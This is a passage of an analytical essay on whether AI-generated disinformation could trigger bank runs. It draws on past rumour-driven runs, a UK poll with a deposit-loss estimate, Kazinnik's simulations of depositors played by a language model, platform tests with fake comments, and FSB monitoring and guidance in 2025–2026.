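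The available examples of false stories did not involve AI. In May 2019, WhatsApp messages warned customers of Metro Bank, a British lender, that it was about to fail and that they should empty their accounts and safe deposit boxes. Queues formed at branches in west London, and photographs of them spread on Twitter. The photographs were real, but they had the effect that the FSB imagined fake pictures could have. The bank denied the rumour, but its shares fell by around a tenth at the start of the next week. A few days later it raised £375 million from investors, and the alarm passed.

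The story that Metro Bank was about to fail was false but plausible. In January 2019 the bank had admitted to misjudging the risk of some of its loans, so it needed more capital, and its share price had already collapsed. Deposits fell by about £2 billion in the first half of the year. How much of that fall was due to the WhatsApp messages is unknown, because customers were also reacting to the January announcement.

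Bulgaria had a more dangerous case in June 2014. A run had just brought down the country's fourth-largest bank when anonymous texts and emails claimed that other banks were in trouble. Depositors withdrew about 800 million leva (€400 million) from First Investment Bank in a single day. Police arrested several people on suspicion of spreading the rumours. The European Commission approved a government credit line of 3.3 billion leva for the banks, and First Investment Bank survived. In this case somebody does seem to have spread alarm deliberately, using nothing more advanced than a mailing list, and it worked because depositors had seen another bank fail that month.

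Both cases resemble the American runs that Correia, Luck and Verner found in old newspapers, where false rumours were most dangerous to banks that already had problems. They also suggest that plausible rumours have never been hard to write. If generative AI changes the danger, it will probably do so by letting one person produce many versions of a rumour for many banks, or a fake video of a chief executive where there used to be only a text message.

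### Missing cases and missing comparisons

There is no documented case from 2025 or 2026 in which falsehoods made with AI caused a bank run or moved a major market. They may well have moved the prices of thinly traded shares. The FBI received about 1,600 complaints in 2025 about fraudulent investment clubs, with losses of $160 million, and it says that such clubs use AI-generated videos and voices of trusted figures. If the organisers tell enough members to buy a thinly traded share, its price will rise. But the FBI did not say how many of these clubs used AI or what happened to the shares.

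The absence of a known case is weaker evidence than it looks, because victims have reasons to keep quiet. BDO cited a survey in which fewer than one in seven fraud offences in England and Wales reached the police, and said that companies fear bad publicity. A bank that has lost deposits after a rumour has even more to fear, since announcing it could lead the remaining customers to withdraw their money. A bank could not hide a large run, but a small one that it met from its own cash might leave no public trace. The same is true of a forged video that a finance director recognised as fake.

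There is also an opposite bias, because fakes that have an effect are more likely to be reported. Journalists wrote about the Pentagon picture because shares fell. Michigan Public reported that other apparently AI-made pictures, claiming to show an explosion at the White House, appeared soon afterwards, but those are not known for moving markets. Nobody has counted the fakes that traders and depositors ignored, so the known cases cannot be used to estimate the odds that the next one will succeed. They also cannot show how much AI contributed. Measuring that would require showing similar falsehoods, some made with AI and some without, to similar people, and no real panic provides those conditions.

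## Experiments, simulations and official monitoring of the threat

The closest thing to such a comparison is a poll of 500 people in Britain. In February 2025 Say No to Disinfo, a research company, and Fenimore Harper, a communications firm, used AI to invent a disinformation campaign against banks and showed samples of it to bank customers. The samples included false headlines, websites and social media posts, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Study suggests AI-generated ‘fake news’ could harm banks* (2025). The researchers produced the material with very little effort, and in one test they could generate 1,000 tweets in under a minute.

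Tech Monitor reported that, after seeing the samples, 33.6% of respondents said they were extremely likely to move their money and 27.2% somewhat likely. The researchers estimated that £10 of social media advertising could move as much as £1 million in deposits.

The researchers estimated that 1,000 adverts would lead at least 405 people to withdraw their money. In the survey, 608 in a thousand said they might, so the researchers seem to have discounted the answers by a third. Multiplying 405 by £8,267, the average balance in a British account, gives £3.3 million. Allowing for people who would hear the rumour from someone else raised the total to £10.7 million. About 60% of respondents said they would share the content with one to three people and another 20% with more, according to Basic Thinking (2025), a German technology site. The last input was the price of adverts, according to Reuters'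 *AI-generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025).

The estimate rests on the doubtful assumption that people scrolling through their phones pay as much attention to adverts as people in a poll pay to what the pollster shows them. Most adverts are ignored, so 1,000 of them will reach far fewer than 1,000 attentive readers. The allowance for sharing makes the estimate stranger still, because £10.7 million is the money of about 1,300 customers at the average balance, which is more than the number of adverts.

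The headline figure also implies that it costs about eight pence to get a customer to move their savings. British banks have often offered new customers £150 or more to switch accounts. Fear may be a stronger motive than a bonus, but hardly that much stronger. If the estimate were right, £20,000 of adverts could drain the £2 billion of ready money from the hypothetical bank described earlier, and a short seller could make back that cost many times over, yet no such attack is known.

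Saying that one would move money is also much easier than moving it. The respondents did not have to open another account or redirect their salaries, and they did not hear a bank's denial. Someone with £8,267 in a British bank had little reason to withdraw it, because deposit insurance covered up to £85,000 at the time. The poll could also understate withdrawals, because it asked about each person's own reaction, and depositors who see others leaving have more reason to leave. The answers are good evidence that such stories alarm people, but they do not reliably indicate how many would move their money.

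Neither Reuters nor Tech Monitor mentions a comparison group that read rumours written by a person. Without one, the figures don't show what AI adds beyond speed and low cost.

The paper recommended that banks monitor social media in real time, connect that monitoring to data on withdrawals, and invest in disinformation specialists. Fenimore Harper's business is countering misinformation and monitoring the media with AI, according to its Online.PR directory entry, *Fenimore Harper Communications*, so it has a commercial interest in this advice. The advice may still be sound, and the FSB had made a similar suggestion about social media in its October 2024 report on depositors. But the commercial interest is a reason to discount the paper's highest estimates. Woody Malouf, head of financial crime at the financial technology company Revolut, told Reuters that he thought such an event unlikely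 but possible, and that social media platforms had to do more to stop it.

### Depositors played by a language model

A cheaper way to study the same decision is to have a language model play the depositors. In *Bank Run, Interrupted*, Kazinnik (2024) had a model play a series of imaginary people with specified demographic characteristics and asked how they would respond to different bank runs. In 2024 the FSB, referring to a 2023 version of this work, cited the method as a possible tool for supervisors.

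The version in the journal *Management Science* includes a check against real people. According to the *Online Appendix for "Bank Run, Interrupted"*, Kazinnik put the scenario to 1,200 Americans in March 2025, asking them to imagine that a run had begun at another bank in their state, that they had some uninsured deposits in their own bank, and that a popular user had posted a tweet ending "Cash is king. Get out now!" Seven of the eight groups received one more piece of information. Depending on the group, a friend had already withdrawn, the bank had sent an email or a text, or a headline quoted the president or the chairman of the Federal Reserve saying that the banks were sound. One group read a headline about mild November weather. Everyone then answered yes or no to whether they planned to withdraw.

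The most effective response was a direct, personal message from the bank. According to *Bank Run, Interrupted*, such messages substantially reduced people's intention to withdraw their money when they combined strong reassurance with an explicit statement about the bank's survival.

Kazinnik then used the results in a model of contagion with 600 depositors, who have about eight contacts each. A depositor has a belief between 0 and 1 about how much danger the bank is in, and tends to withdraw when it passes a personal threshold, which averages 0.56. The belief rises as her contacts withdraw. Once their influence reaches full strength, the rule for each round is:

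logit(new belief) = logit(old belief) + share of contacts who have withdrawn

Here logit(b) means the natural logarithm of b / (1 − b). Suppose a depositor's belief starts at 0.40 and half of her contacts have withdrawn. If she learns nothing else, her belief rises to 0.52 after one round and to 0.64 after two, which takes her past the average threshold. The bank's message changes how inclined depositors are to withdraw, and Kazinnik holds every other setting fixed, so any systematic difference between the simulated runs comes from the message.

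This makes the method useful for comparing messages. A supervisor could test hundreds of versions of a denial overnight, at a small fraction of the cost of surveying people about each one, and a forger could use the same method to find the most frightening rumour.

The simulation is much less useful for predicting how much money would leave a bank. Kazinnik checked the model against what people said they would do, so it has the same weakness as the British poll. The check is also weak for depositors who had not finished high school, who made up a quarter of the simulated sample but only about 1% of the human one, or roughly a dozen people. The experiment also did not vary whether a person or an AI had written the tweet.

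The explanations that Google's Gemma, the model in the experiment, gave for its answers read like those people gave, but they did not come from experience. One person who would have left the money alone had worked at a bank during the attacks of September 2001 and remembered the "mad dashes". Gemma invented a depositor who had "been through ups and downs" and learned that panicking never helped.

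The contagion model is another source of uncertainty. In recent runs, depositors have heard news simultaneously through official announcements, private networks and social media, and their withdrawals have changed what others were saying. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) concludes that a single description of this process is hard to validate across banks and episodes, and that small errors in it can matter. Kazinnik's ranking of messages therefore deserves more trust than any forecast of how far a run would spread.

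### How often people and platforms miss a fake

Testing the FSB's claim that fakes are easier to make than to detect requires two error rates, the share of fakes that get through and the share of genuine items that people or software wrongly reject. Evidence from real platforms gives a rough idea of the first but little information about the second.

The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Social Media Platforms Host and Profit from Scams* examined adverts, mainly on Facebook, that led Canadians to imitation news sites during an election. In its national survey, 40% of those who answered on this point said they recognised the deception only later. The true share is probably higher, because people who were still deceived could not have reported it.

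The NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, tested social media platforms by buying fake comments. On Instagram, the number that appeared under adverts within 72 hours was 340% of what the researchers expected. About 25% got through on X and 21% on YouTube. Facebook blocked more, and TikTok let none through. False agreement of this kind could also feed a bank run, although these comments were not deepfakes and people were selling fake engagement long before generative AI. The wide range of results suggests that a platform's effort makes a large difference. However, strict policing by a single company offers limited protection, because a forger can choose the platform with the weakest controls.

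Both results are consistent with the FSB's claim, though neither tests it directly. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks*, a study of AI in real influence campaigns, offers some evidence against the claim. It found that AI had made content faster to produce but that the quality was still low. Low quality helps defenders, but that advantage may not last. A British regulator's 2026 survey of future risks, which Mondaq summarised, warned that the main sign of a crime may become "suspicious perfection" rather than an anomaly. Many fraud systems look for anomalies, so criminals who can fabricate a consistent set of documents, accounts and messages would be harder to catch.

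### What financial authorities monitor

South Africa, which held the G20 presidency in 2025, asked the Financial Stability Board (FSB) how authorities could keep track of AI in finance. The FSB answered in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). It surveyed its members early that year and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation.

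Most of the authorities collected some data on AI, usually by asking financial firms how they used it. Fewer than half collected it every year, and none more often. A table in the report shows how authorities monitored the four leading vulnerabilities of 2024, but it has no row for fraud or disinformation.

Fraud and disinformation do appear among the indicators that the FSB suggested for future use, in a passage of about half a page. It proposed that authorities consider:

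- counting fraud cases that involve generative AI, such as deepfakes, synthetic identities and fraudulent claims, and judging how well firms are prepared for them;
- tracking false news and manipulated media made with AI that influence investors or market sentiment, and assessing the possible effect on market stability;
- analysing customer complaints for patterns, as an early signal that AI fraud or disinformation is increasing.

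Elsewhere in the report, the FSB distinguishes direct indicators, which measure a vulnerability, from proxies, which give only indirect evidence of it, but it does not classify these three. A count of fraud cases would be a direct indicator if victims could tell when AI was involved, but the FBI's figures show how uncertain that is. Complaints are a proxy. They may work reasonably well for fraud, where someone has lost money and wants it back, but a customer who moves her deposits because of a false story may have nothing to complain about.

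The proposal on disinformation is the vaguest of the three. For cyber incidents, the FSB could point authorities to FIRE, a standard reporting format it had developed. It offered no equivalent for false stories, and did not explain who should collect them or how to judge their influence. None of the three indicators includes withdrawals. Comparing the spread of a rumour with deposit movements, as the British researchers advised, would at least show whether withdrawals rose as the rumour spread. The comparison would also have to be made quickly, because an annual survey would record a run like those of March 2023 long after it happened.

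Even a simple count of incidents depends on what is included. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a public monitor of AI incidents, which the FSB lists as a source on cyber incidents. The monitor collects news stories and sorts them into incidents, where harm has occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could. Its entry *AI-Driven Fake News Could Trigger Bank Runs, UK Study Warns* (2025) gathers coverage of the British poll under the label "AI Hazard". The label is reasonable under the OECD's definitions, since no bank run had taken place. But an authority that counted entries about AI and bank runs would have recorded an increase in February 2025 because two firms had published a poll.

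Attributing a price move is harder still. To measure the effect of the false Pentagon picture, an analyst would have to estimate how share prices would have moved that morning without it. The FSB acknowledged similar difficulties when it discussed trading by AI, where it had found no direct indicators and little evidence of an effect on markets. One study it cited avoided part of the problem by examining trading during ChatGPT outages. An outage has a clear beginning and end and is usually unrelated to the day's financial news, whereas a false story often spreads because investors are already nervous, which makes its own effect difficult to isolate.

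### The FSB's statements in 2026

In 2026 the FSB's work on AI concentrated on how financial firms should use it and on the cyber risk from the most advanced models. In June it published a draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Financial Stability Board, 2026) for comment, intended to help the boards and senior managers of financial institutions. It asked respondents whether the draft had left out any substantive risks. The practices are not an international standard. They were not a response to the most advanced models, though some would help with the risks these models pose, as the law firm Orrick (2026) noted.

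The final version followed in October with 12 practices, which Lai (2026), in *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*, described as a way to help firms benefit from AI while managing its risks. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) likewise presented them as a framework for governing AI inside firms. Such a framework applies to the systems a bank chooses to install, and much less to a video that a stranger makes about the bank. When news coverage of the June draft mentioned fraud, it was as something AI helps to detect, as in 2017. MEXC's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) listed fraud detection among the tasks that firms already gave to AI agents.

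Bailey's August letter to the G20 came closer to the subject because it dealt with outside threats. The Financial Stability Board (2026) said in its press release that he wanted governments to support the safe release of advanced models and wanted financial firms to be able to recover from disruption. The release mentions neither fraud nor disinformation. Bailey did express concern in the letter about a loss of confidence, but as a consequence of cyber attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* quotes him as writing that changes in cyber risk "could undermine market confidence system-wide", especially because so many firms depend on a few suppliers.

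Cyber attacks can also make disinformation more effective. The British researchers pointed out that hackers who stole a bank's customer records could aim a false story at the people most likely to act on it. A real breach would make the story more believable too, since the bank could not truthfully deny that something had gone wrong.
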